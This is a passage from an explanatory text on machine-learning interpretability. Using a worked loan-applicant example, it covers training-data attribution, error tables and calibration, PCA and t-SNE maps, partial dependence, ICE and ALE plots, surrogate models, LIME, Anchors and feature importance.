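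The scores were low for years, until *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculated the influence of each case exactly instead of approximating it. Its method works backwards through the whole training run and adds up how the weight of each case affected the final prediction at every step. The table shows results with 1% of the data removed.

| Test | Model | Exact influence | Cheaper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
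| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier | 0.96 | 0.25 (best earlier method) |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, a language model | 0.97 | no better than guessing (earlier methods) |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier | 0.91 | 0.34 (a tenth of the backward runs) |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model with 92 million parameters | 0.995 | 0.39 (a tenth of the backward runs) |

Predicting the effect of removing data is therefore possible in deep networks, but the exact method needs a separate backward run for each prediction, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A lender with a small model could easily do this. For a large language model, explaining one answer would take several times as much computation as the original training. Chen and colleagues tried using one backward run for many predictions. This worked better than the other shortcuts they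 tested, but it lost most of the accuracy, as the table shows.

The high scores also depend on favourable conditions. The researchers fixed every random choice in training, so the scores apply to one particular model, not to what a new training run would produce. Accuracy can fall as more data is removed. For the second image classifier, the score dropped to 0.78 when 5% was missing. The language models had done most of their learning before the experiments began, and the method covered only the last stage, fine-tuning, which used 2,048 passages of text in the test by Chen and colleagues.

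### Finding the source of what a language model has learned

Researchers still rely on approximations for the much larger body of text in a language model's main training. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of them on small language models. They removed every sentence with a particular grammatical pattern or fact, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only test questions that the model trained on all the text got right and the second model got wrong. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contained that pattern or fact.

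The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but no more than 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35%, and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

The other sentences were often relevant in a looser way. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". When one of the methods was tested on facts using Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. This may be partly because language models often learn a fact from no single source. After the researchers removed the sentences supporting each fact, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

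In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Removing one of the 50 would probably change little, so a low score for each may be accurate, but a good method should still rank them above unrelated documents. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

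Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual loss. Its gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. If the model is 99% sure of the word that states the fact, that word counts for only a hundredth of its full weight, and the rest of the document outweighs it. When they used a loss without this factor and scored only the ten most influential words or parts of words in each document, the share of the right documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

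They also tested the new loss by actually retraining the model on a separate set of facts. Deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46%. These are large gains, but the main comparison of methods took about 2,400 GPU hours for a fairly small model.

Studies disagree about whether influence methods are better than a search for similar text. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, then deleted the ten examples per fact that each method ranked highest. Deleting the examples chosen by attribution methods removed more of the false answers than deleting those chosen by simpler methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their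 claim about whose data mattered. This is a practical concern if attribution is used to decide payments to writers or artists.

### Tracing an answer to matching text

Systems available today mostly use simpler methods. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built for the Allen Institute for AI's open language models, searches 3.2 billion training documents for exact matches with a model's answer. It finds the longest matching stretches of text, keeps those with the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

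A user who asks about Seattle's Space Needle might see a web page with the same sentence about the 1962 World's Fair as the answer, and can check whether the page looks reliable. In tests, another language model rated the first document shown an average of 1.82 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues caution against treating the matches as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it, because the system finds documents that resemble the answer without retraining the model to test whether they affected it.

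Exact matching also misses text that a model has reworded. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested code snippets with renamed variables, OLMoTrace fell well behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words). Systems that don't depend on exact wording also have trouble with disguised requests. The best method in *DataDignity* (2026) placed the source document in its top ten 77% of the time for plain questions, but only 44% for disguised ones.

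Matches may also be rare in the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a language model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's written reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A small share is expected because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the matches about where the decision came from.

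### Do people want these explanations?

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed six developers and four users of AI systems, mostly in areas such as health care and recruitment. None of the ten knew of training-data attribution. The researchers found the participants through their own contacts and interviewed no one in Ana's position, as the subject of a decision.

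The four users had little interest in how individual records had affected a model. A doctor was curious about training data but called looking into it "a luxury", and wanted to see similar past cases, which nearest-neighbour methods provide, to judge how far to trust a prediction. People who used chatbots wanted examples that would help them ask better questions. The developers were more enthusiastic because they spent much of their time looking for faulty data, although one doubted that a single record from a large dataset would be informative.

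The team followed this up with a survey of 31 developers, reported in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024). Participants investigated errors in two imaginary products, a bird-identification app and a credit-scoring app. They could ask what would happen if a training case was removed, relabelled or given ten times the weight. No option was clearly more popular than the others, although most research focuses on removal. Participants significantly preferred seeing ten training cases at once to seeing one. Ten was the survey's maximum, so some may have wanted more.

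## Visualising results: plots of errors and of how predictions change

Developers plot a model's outputs mainly to find out how often the model is right and how its predictions change when an input changes. Checking for errors requires cases with known outcomes, but plotting how predictions change requires only the model and some inputs. The second kind of plot can therefore look as convincing for a model that predicts badly as for one that predicts well.

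### How often the model is right

A confusion matrix is a table that counts each kind of correct and incorrect prediction. Suppose the lender tests its model on 200 borrowers who received loans before it began using the model, so it knows who repaid. The table below splits these borrowers by time in the job.

| Group | Repaid, model approves | Repaid, model refuses | Defaulted, model approves | Defaulted, model refuses | Accuracy |
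|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or more | 76 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 78% |
| Less than two years | 60 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 78% |
| Everyone | 136 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 78% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it makes very different mistakes. Among people who repaid, it refuses 5% of those with at least two years in their job and 25% of those with less. Among people who defaulted, it approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Ana has less than two years in her job, so the table gives her a reason to question the refusal. The figures for defaulters are rough because each group has only 20, so one person changes the rate by five percentage points.

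Once the lender starts using the model, it no longer learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It therefore cannot tell from its later records how often it turns away good payers, which is the mistake that matters most to Ana.

Calibration plots compare predicted probabilities with what happened. Cases with similar predicted risks are grouped, and each group's average prediction is plotted against the share of its cases where the event occurred. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. For example, if 100 applicants have a predicted default risk of 20% and 20 of them default, their point is on the diagonal. But if 4 of those defaults came from 50 applicants with long service and 16 from the other 50, the actual rates are 8% and 32%, which separate plots for the two groups would show. A model can also be well calibrated without distinguishing higher-risk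 borrowers from lower-risk ones. If a fifth of all borrowers default, a model that predicts 20% for everyone is perfectly calibrated.

For numerical predictions, such as next year's income, developers can plot prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability. About 900 of 1,000 new cases should fall inside their 90% intervals. This total can also hide differences between groups. If the intervals contain the true value for 94% of 800 common cases and 74% of 200 unusual ones, the total is still 900. Ana owes more than anyone in the lender's records, so an interval that worked for past applicants might not work for her.

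### Maps of many cases

Error tables work well when the analyst knows which groups to compare. For photographs, or data with hundreds of features, analysts often draw a two-dimensional map with one point per case, colour the errors, and look for clusters.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and uses these as the axes of a map. Two points are never further apart on the map than in the full data, but points that look close may be far apart in a direction that the map leaves out.

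A PCA map can make an unusual case look ordinary. In the lender's records, debt always equals half of income minus 5, so the four applicants vary only along that line and in their time in the job. A PCA map of the four therefore loses no information. But if the analyst adds Ana to it, she appears on a straight line between P3 and P4. With time in the job coded as 0 or 1, she is 6.7 units from P4 on the map and 11.2 in the full data. PCA discarded the direction in which her debt is too high for her income, because no past applicant varied in that direction.

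Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep neighbours together instead of preserving distances. t-SNE converts the distances between cases into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the points around until the map gives similar probabilities. UMAP links each case to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked cases end up close to each other. Cases that are close together on these maps are often similar in the original data, but:

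- the distance between two clusters may mean very little
- a large cluster isn't necessarily more varied than a small one
- the axes have no meaning of their own
- a different setting for the number of neighbours can split or merge clusters, and t-SNE can even produce clusters from random data.

If errors cluster on a map, the analyst still has to look at those cases to find out what they have in common.

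### How the average prediction changes

A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows what a model would predict on average if everyone had the same value of one feature. For a model f and n cases, the formula is:

PD(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all cases i of f(x, the other features of case i)

The analyst writes the value x into every record, leaves the other features alone, runs the model on the altered records and averages the results. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. Here are the lender's four records with everyone's income set to 30 and then to 50:

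| Applicant | Debt | Two years in job | Score at income 30 | Score at income 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | yes | 30 | 50 |
| P2 | 20 | yes | 20 | 40 |
| P3 | 10 | no | 20 | 40 |
| P4 | 20 | no | 10 | 30 |
| Mean | | | 20 | 40 |

The mean rises by one point for each extra thousand of income, as in the lender's formula. The average scores in the actual records rise only half as fast, from 25 for the two applicants who earn 30 to 35 for the two who earn 50, because the higher earners also owe more. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) calls a plot of these observed averages a marginal plot. It mixes the effects of income and debt, so it is a poor guide to how income alone affects the model's score.

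### When an average hides opposite effects

Each applicant's row in the table gives two points on an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced these plots. The formula is the same as for partial dependence but without the averaging:

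ICE for case i, at x = f(x, the other features of case i)

The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves. The lender's four ICE curves for income are parallel because an extra 20 of income adds 20 points for everyone. This is a sign that income doesn't interact with the other features, meaning its effect doesn't depend on their values.

Now suppose the lender adds savings to its model. Each thousand of savings adds a point for applicants with less than two years in their job and subtracts one for everyone else.

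| Applicant | Two years in job | Score with no savings | Score with savings of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | yes | 30 | 20 |
| P2 | yes | 40 | 30 |
| P3 | no | 20 | 30 |
| P4 | no | 30 | 40 |
| Mean | | 30 | 30 |

Savings change everyone's score by 10 points, and the curves for P1 and P3 cross, but the average curve is completely flat, which can make savings seem irrelevant. Savings of 10 would also raise Ana's score from 15 to 25, enough for a loan.

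Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with 1,000 simulated cases in which one feature strongly raised or lowered the outcome, depending on whether another feature was positive. The partial dependence curve suggested no meaningful relationship, but the ICE curves rose for some cases and fell for others. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was also nearly flat. When they coloured the ICE curves by number of rooms, they found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones. To make such differences easier to see, they subtracted each curve's starting value so that all the curves began at zero.

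The problem also occurs in practical forecasting. *On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting* (2026) reports that the ICE curves for one feature in a heat demand model were so diverse that their average did not represent them. But *VINE* (2019) points out that ICE plots become hard to read as the number of cases grows, because the lines cover each other. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) suggests drawing separate partial dependence curves for different values of a second feature, which is easier to read if the analyst can guess which feature to use.

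### When features change together

Half of the eight altered records in the income example describe people who don't appear in the data: two have an income of 30 and a debt of 20, and two have an income of 50 and a debt of 10. This causes no trouble if the lender's formula is the right one, but other formulas fit the records just as well, and their partial dependence curves for income are completely different:

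| Formula, before the 10 for time in the job | Mean at income 30 | Mean at income 50 |
|---|---|---|
| income − debt | 20 | 40 |
| half of income + 5 | 25 | 35 |
| debt + 10 | 30 | 30 |

Each curve correctly describes its own model, but an analyst who wants to learn about applicants in general would get a different answer from each. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) draws partial dependence curves for a set of models that fit about equally well. If the curves agree, the effect probably doesn't depend on the choice of model. If they diverge, the data are not enough to determine the effect.

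Apley developed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to reduce the need for unrealistic cases. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals that contain similar numbers of cases.
2. For each case, calculate the prediction at the top and bottom of its own interval, leaving its other features alone, and subtract one from the other.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
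4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

As a formula, where z(k) is the top of interval k and z(k−1) is the bottom:

ALE(x) = the sum, over intervals up to x, of the average of [f(z(k), other features) − f(z(k−1), other features)] − a constant

Suppose the lender uses one interval that ends at an income of 30 and another that runs from 30 to 50. P2 and P4 are in the upper interval. Raising their income from 30 to 50 adds 20 points to each score, so the curve rises by 20, from −10 to 10 after the shift. The curve has the same slope as the partial dependence curve. The interval is so wide that the method still creates an artificial record with an income of 30 and a debt of 20. With thousands of records, the intervals could be narrow enough that every altered record stays close to a real one.

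Apley tested this with 200 simulated cases in which two features were nearly equal and the outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. The partial dependence curve for a decision tree was badly wrong at low values of the first feature, because it included predictions for combinations with no data. The ALE curve stayed close to the true effect. With neural networks trained on 50 new samples, ALE was accurate every time, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be of much use. ALE also takes less computation, since partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions for a curve with 50 points.

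Partial dependence can fail on real data too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests whether partial dependence curves can reconstruct a model's predictions. For one model of a telescope dataset, the reconstruction was far worse than predicting the model's average prediction every time. The researchers excluded the dataset because it dominated their overall results, and acknowledged that this removed the clearest real example of the failure they warn about. They reproduced the problem in simulations by increasing the correlation between features.

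Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that ALE curves are more sensitive to the number of cases than partial dependence curves. They also found that using the training data for either type of plot caused negligible bias in practice, so having more cases usually mattered more than holding some out of training. ALE also cannot separate two features if one exactly determines the other. The three lending formulas would still give three different ALE curves, however narrow the intervals. If a model multiplies two correlated features, its partial dependence curve for either one can be flat while its ALE curve is U-shaped. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful, and recommends looking at both features together.

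### Plots that conceal discrimination

A developer can exploit the gaps in the data to make a model look fair. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, altered models so that they gave misleading outputs for unrealistic combinations of features but kept nearly all their original predictions for real people. This flattened the partial dependence curves for the driver's age in a model of car insurance claims, and for age and race in a model of whether offenders would commit another crime. The method worked even in a simulation where the features were only weakly correlated (0.3 for each pair).

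This is a practical concern because US insurance regulators recommend such plots. According to Xin and colleagues, the regulators expect insurers that set prices with tree-based models to supply plots of how each feature relates to the outcome. Someone could also manipulate the plot without changing the model. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) shifted curves in a chosen direction by changing the data used to draw them.

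Adding ICE curves can help to detect manipulation by revealing anomalies, according to the International Actuarial Association's *Questions from the Model Risk Management Webinar* (2025). This check is not foolproof. The formula "debt + 10" gives a flat income curve for every individual as well as on average, yet it scores the lender's high earners above its low earners because the high earners owe more.

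In *When AI Transparency Backfires*, Huang and Hooker recommend checking the model's outputs for real groups of customers, for example by age band. For the lender, this would give average scores of 25 at an income of 30 and 35 at an income of 50, whichever formula it used. The gap alone wouldn't prove that the model uses income, since the groups may differ in other ways, but it would be a reason to investigate.

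### How people misread the plots

Even accurate plots are easy to misunderstand. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, along with plots of how each feature affected the prediction. The researchers had deliberately damaged the data by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a sharp spike at age 38, and the researchers asked the data scientists directly about the relationship between age and income.

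Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the software because it was public and popular.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, few could accurately describe the charts. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to matter most. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but just as likely to consider it ready for use.

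Less experienced readers have trouble with more basic things, such as axes. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), some experts in business processes assumed that items higher on the vertical axis were more important, and some found a plot with two vertical axes confusing. Even specialists find interactions between features hard to read. The participants who tested *FINCH* (2025), a tool for exploring how features combine, all had a lot of machine learning experience, but they found the interaction display the most difficult part. One also mistook the uncertainty shown on the plot for uncertainty about the prediction.

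### Interactive tools and what they can tell Ana

Interactive tools let people change a case and see the new prediction immediately. In Google's What-If Tool, a user can select one person, edit any feature, draw that person's response curve and find the most similar person with a different result. The tool also has a page of performance and fairness measures. Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard offers many of the same functions.

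More interaction doesn't necessarily lead to better understanding. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners five questions about a dataset and model. Those given ready-made plots spent a fifth as much time as a comparison group that had to write code for any plots they wanted, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Writing the code may have made the comparison group think harder about the data. People who used the two interactive tools also tended to choose plausible but wrong answers, and reported more mental effort. A newer tool, *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), shows several explanations of the same model side by side to expose disagreements. Of the three specialists who tried it, the one without a background in explainable AI had more difficulty connecting the explanations.

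These methods can also help answer questions that aren't about performance. Liao and colleagues suggest partial dependence plots for explaining how a model works overall, and partial dependence plots, ALE and the What-If Tool for answering "what if" questions. For a question about Ana herself, an average curve is a poor substitute for her own, as the savings example showed.

Her own curve still describes only the model, so it cannot show whether a pay rise would lead her to borrow more or make her more likely to repay. An analyst needs an accurate model and strong assumptions to read a partial dependence curve as showing cause and effect in the real world. The other features must account for whatever affects both income and repayment, and none of them can be affected by income, as debt could easily be.

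The plots also don't explain why Ana scored 15, because they don't divide her score among income, debt and time in the job. Each of her curves changes only one feature, so they would not show some ways for her to get the loan. An income of 45 or a debt of 20 would not be enough alone, but together they would give her a score of 25.

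## Surrogate models: imitating a complex model with a simple one

A surrogate is a short decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complex model. Because it is a complete model, it can show how the complex model combines its features, unlike plots that change one feature at a time.

The lender would still decide on loans with its complex model, and would use the surrogate only to explain those decisions. If it decided with the simple rule instead, the rule would explain the decisions exactly, but some applicants would get different results. A surrogate also learns from the complex model's answers, including the wrong ones, whereas a model built to replace the complex one would learn from what happened to past borrowers.

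*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore separates accuracy from fidelity, or faithfulness. The lender's model was right about 78% of the 200 borrowers in its test. A surrogate that always agreed with it would be perfectly faithful and still wrong about 22% of them. According to the same review, researchers usually judge a surrogate by comparing its accuracy with the complex model's. This is a weaker test than counting how often the two models agree, because two models that are each right about 78% of 200 borrowers could disagree about as many as 88 of them.

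### Imitating the whole model

A global surrogate imitates the model's behaviour as a whole. The analyst:

1. chooses a set of inputs, either real cases or invented ones
2. runs the complex model on each input and records the output
3. fits a simple model to those outputs
4. measures how often the two models agree, preferably on inputs not used in step 3.

Suppose an analyst fits a rule to the lender's decisions on the four past applicants and Ana. The rule approves anyone who has been in the job for two years, and anyone else whose income is above 40. The last row of the table shows a new applicant.

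| Applicant | Income | Debt | Two years in job | Lender's score | Lender's decision | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 30 | 10 | yes | 30 | approval | approval |
| P2 | 50 | 20 | yes | 40 | approval | approval |
| P3 | 30 | 10 | no | 20 | refusal | refusal |
| P4 | 50 | 20 | no | 30 | approval | approval |
| Ana | 40 | 25 | no | 15 | refusal | refusal |
| New | 30 | 20 | yes | 20 | refusal | approval |

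The surrogate gives the same decision as the lender's model for the first five applicants but not for the new one, because it doesn't use debt. Ana could conclude from it that her debt made no difference, when a debt of 15 would have got her the loan.

How often the surrogate agrees with the lender depends on which cases the analyst checks. Three incomes (30, 40 and 50), three debts (10, 20 and 30) and two possible answers about time in the job give 18 combinations. The surrogate matches the lender's decision on 13 of them, or 72%. A tree with more branches could match all 18, but it would be harder to read.

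Different surrogates can match a model's decisions perfectly and still give different explanations. The rule "approve after two years in the job, otherwise approve if debt is between 15 and 22" also matches the first five decisions, but it does not use income and would give Ana a completely different reason for her refusal.

### LIME: imitating the model near one case

A simple rule may describe a complex model well near one case even if no simple rule describes it everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to develop LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It has four steps:

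1. Make altered copies of the case. For a text, this means deleting random words. For a photograph, it means greying out random patches, and for a table, changing the values.
2. Run the complex model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher for copies closer to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, so that errors on close copies count most. This is called a sparse linear model, and its coefficients are the explanation.

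As a formula, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises:

the sum, over copies z, of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the distance from x to z and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. If LIME were applied directly to Ana's score, it would recover the lender's formula, which adds one point for each thousand of income, subtracts one for each thousand of debt, and adds 10 for two years in the job.

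The usual software for tables splits each feature into four ranges and scores the ranges, such as "debt above 20". Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that this version ignores features the model doesn't use, apart from sampling noise. But the explanation depends only on which ranges a case falls into, so a small pay rise that takes Ana across a boundary could change her explanation completely, while a larger one within the same range would not change it. Garreau and von Luxburg also found misleading results for models built from decision trees.

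Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any one prediction, so they knew which features LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the relevant features in simple models, but they did not check the sizes of the weights it assigned.

LIME can also expose a bad model. One classifier sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the wolf-and-husky example with a real classifier, which they had trained to rely on snow. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The students answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group, so some may have changed their answers because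 they looked more carefully the second time.

According to Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, LIME was still among the most widely adopted methods in 2026, along with SHAP, which calculates scores based on Shapley values.

### Anchors: a rule that holds the prediction fixed

LIME gives weights without stating how far from the case they apply. The same three researchers addressed this with Anchors, which they published in full in 2018. An anchor is a rule that fits the case and is enough, with high probability, to keep the prediction the same whatever the other features are. Two quantities describe it:

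- precision: the share of inputs fitting the rule that get the same prediction as the case
- coverage: the share of all inputs that fit the rule.

The 18 combinations of income, debt and time in the job can serve to find an anchor for Ana's refusal. She fits every rule in this table:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two years in job | 50% | 67% |
| Less than two years in job, income 40 or less | 33% | 83% |
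| Less than two years in job, income 40 or less, debt 20 or more | 22% | 100% |

If the analyst requires a precision of at least 95%, only the last rule is an anchor. It holds for every possible applicant, because nobody who fits it can score above 40 − 20 = 20. The rule "income 40 or less, debt 25 or more" also has a coverage of 22% and a precision of 100% on these combinations, but it can fail. If Ana had two years in her job, she would still fit this rule and would get the loan.

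For most models, the software has to estimate precision from samples. *MAnchors* (2025), a proposal for speeding up the method, defines a valid rule as one that reaches the required precision with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of error. Among the valid rules, the software picks the one with the highest coverage. An early version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest rule that passed.

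*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives an example from restaurant reviews in which four words together were enough for a positive prediction, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. Such a rule, or anchor, is easy to understand, but *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) warns that anchors for cases near the boundary between two predictions can be very complicated or apply to almost no other cases.

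Anchors can also contradict each other. If the lender accepted a precision of 80%, "less than two years in job, income 40 or less" would be an anchor for Ana's refusal, and "debt 10 or less" would be one for P1's approval. Both have a precision of 83%, and P3 meets the conditions of both. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports such conflicts for every dataset and model tested. An applicant who receives only one anchor cannot tell whether another supports the opposite decision, or whether the model's decision was right.

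### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

LIME's results depend heavily on the width σ. Suppose the analyst explains the lender's decision about Ana (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of her score, and varies only her income. The copies have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the lender approves only those with 50 or 60. The analyst fits a straight line, with a penalty equal to the square of its slope.

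| Width σ | Weight of incomes 30 and 50 | Weight of incomes 20 and 60 | Estimated effect of 10 more income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000015 | almost 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

With a width of 3, income appears not to matter, even though an extra 10 would get Ana the loan, because the copies that show this have too little weight to overcome the penalty. The result also depends on which incomes are drawn at random. If the five incomes had been 32, 38, 41, 47 and 49, every copy would have been refused, and the estimated effect would be zero at any width.

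Real data show the same pattern. *s-LIME* (2022) reports that changing the width could drastically alter explanations of a wine classifier, and that every weight was zero at a width of 0.1. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that some widths can cancel out the weight of a feature the model uses. However, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) reports that with enough samples, the explanation does not jump from one feature to another, though it advises against relying much on the sizes of the weights.

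The choice of copies also matters. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, so it can create the same kind of unrealistic cases as partial dependence plots. A developer can also build a model so that explanations based on sampled inputs don't show its actual behaviour.

### How much repeated runs disagree

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) explained 100 photographs ten times each, changing only the random samples. With LIME's default width and more than 2,000 copies per photograph, the overlap between the 20 most important patches in any two runs was about 0.4, which means the two lists shared about 11 patches. The cause was the same as in Ana's example. If a photograph has 20 patches, greying out just one gives the copy a weight of about 0.0000001, so the penalty pushes every score towards zero.

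*Inpainting Insights* (2026) later compared ten runs for each of 100 images too, and reports much better agreement, averaging 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its test first picked the ten patches with the highest average scores, then checked whether the runs ranked them alike. It would therefore not count changes in which patches made the list, which is what Tan and colleagues measured.

For tabular data, LIME's ranking of features can be quite stable from run to run. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a model's income predictions for 120 people, using 5,000 altered copies each time. The typical rank correlation between two runs of LIME was 0.944, and the top three features were usually the same. The scores were less stable. Age's share of the explanation varied about five times as much with LIME as with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also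 uses random samples.

A stable explanation may still be unfaithful. In Patel's experiment, LIME's typical R² was 0.545. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, so LIME's weighted sum typically missed nearly half of that variation around each person. Changes in the explanations also did not show up in R². When Patel grouped ages into three broad bands, LIME's score for age moved by more than its usual variation between runs, but the typical R² hardly changed.

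### How well the repairs work

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists almost 50 methods that adapt LIME. Some choose the copies differently, some adjust the width automatically, and others replace the weighted sum with a tree or a curve. It is hard to know which is best because about half had no public code and many researchers compared their version only with the original LIME.

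Tan and colleagues fix this by drawing most of the copies close to the original, instead of drawing them everywhere and giving most of them almost no weight. This gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 copies.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares a dozen versions on eight datasets, using a neural network as the complex model. The table shows four versions on three datasets. The first number in each cell is the similarity between repeated explanations, and the second is R². The best possible value for both is 1.

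| Method | California house prices | Handwritten digits | Ames house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.999; 0.30 | 0.980; 0.24 | 0.998; 0.87 |
| DLIME | 1.000; 0.26 | 1.000; 0.29 | 1.000; 0.75 |
| GLIME | 0.999; 0.47 | 0.990; 0.51 | 0.994; 0.91 |
| NDT-LIME | 0.973; 0.96 | 0.816; 0.58 | 0.990; 0.71 |

DLIME uses fixed groups of training cases instead of random copies, so it gives the same explanation every time. For the California house prices, however, that explanation captures only about a quarter of the model's local behaviour. Stability is therefore easy to achieve and is weak evidence of faithfulness. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, fits better than LIME on all three datasets without losing much stability.

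NDT-LIME, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos developed, replaces LIME's weighted sum with a neural decision tree, whose branches blend gradually into each other. It had the best fit on six of the eight datasets, but it did worse than ordinary LIME on the Ames house prices and varied more between runs on the digits. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also reports smaller errors than LIME from a surrogate that isn't a weighted sum. However, a blended tree is harder to follow than a short list of weights. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos consider their trees readable, but they tested only stability, fit and how smoothly explanations changed between similar cases, not whether people could understand the trees.

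## Feature influence: dividing a prediction among its inputs

LIME's weights are one kind of feature-influence score. Developers often call such scores "importance", but the word can refer to three different quantities:

- permutation importance: how much the model's errors grow when an analyst shuffles the feature's values among the cases
- sensitivity: how fast the output moves when the feature changes
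- contribution: how much of the gap between one prediction and a baseline comes from the feature. The baseline is a reference case or group, here the lender's four past applicants.

The lender's model gives very different answers for each:

| Feature | Permutation importance | Sensitivity | Contribution to Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 200 | +1 per thousand | 0 |
| Debt | 50 | −1 per thousand | −10 |
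| Two years in job | 50 | +10 for "yes" | −5 |

Income has four times the permutation importance of debt, but it contributed nothing to Ana's score because her income of 40 is exactly average. A higher income would still help her, because the sensitivity is one point per thousand. An income of 50 would get her the loan.

### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. For a model f, a loss L and n cases with known outcomes y, the formula is:

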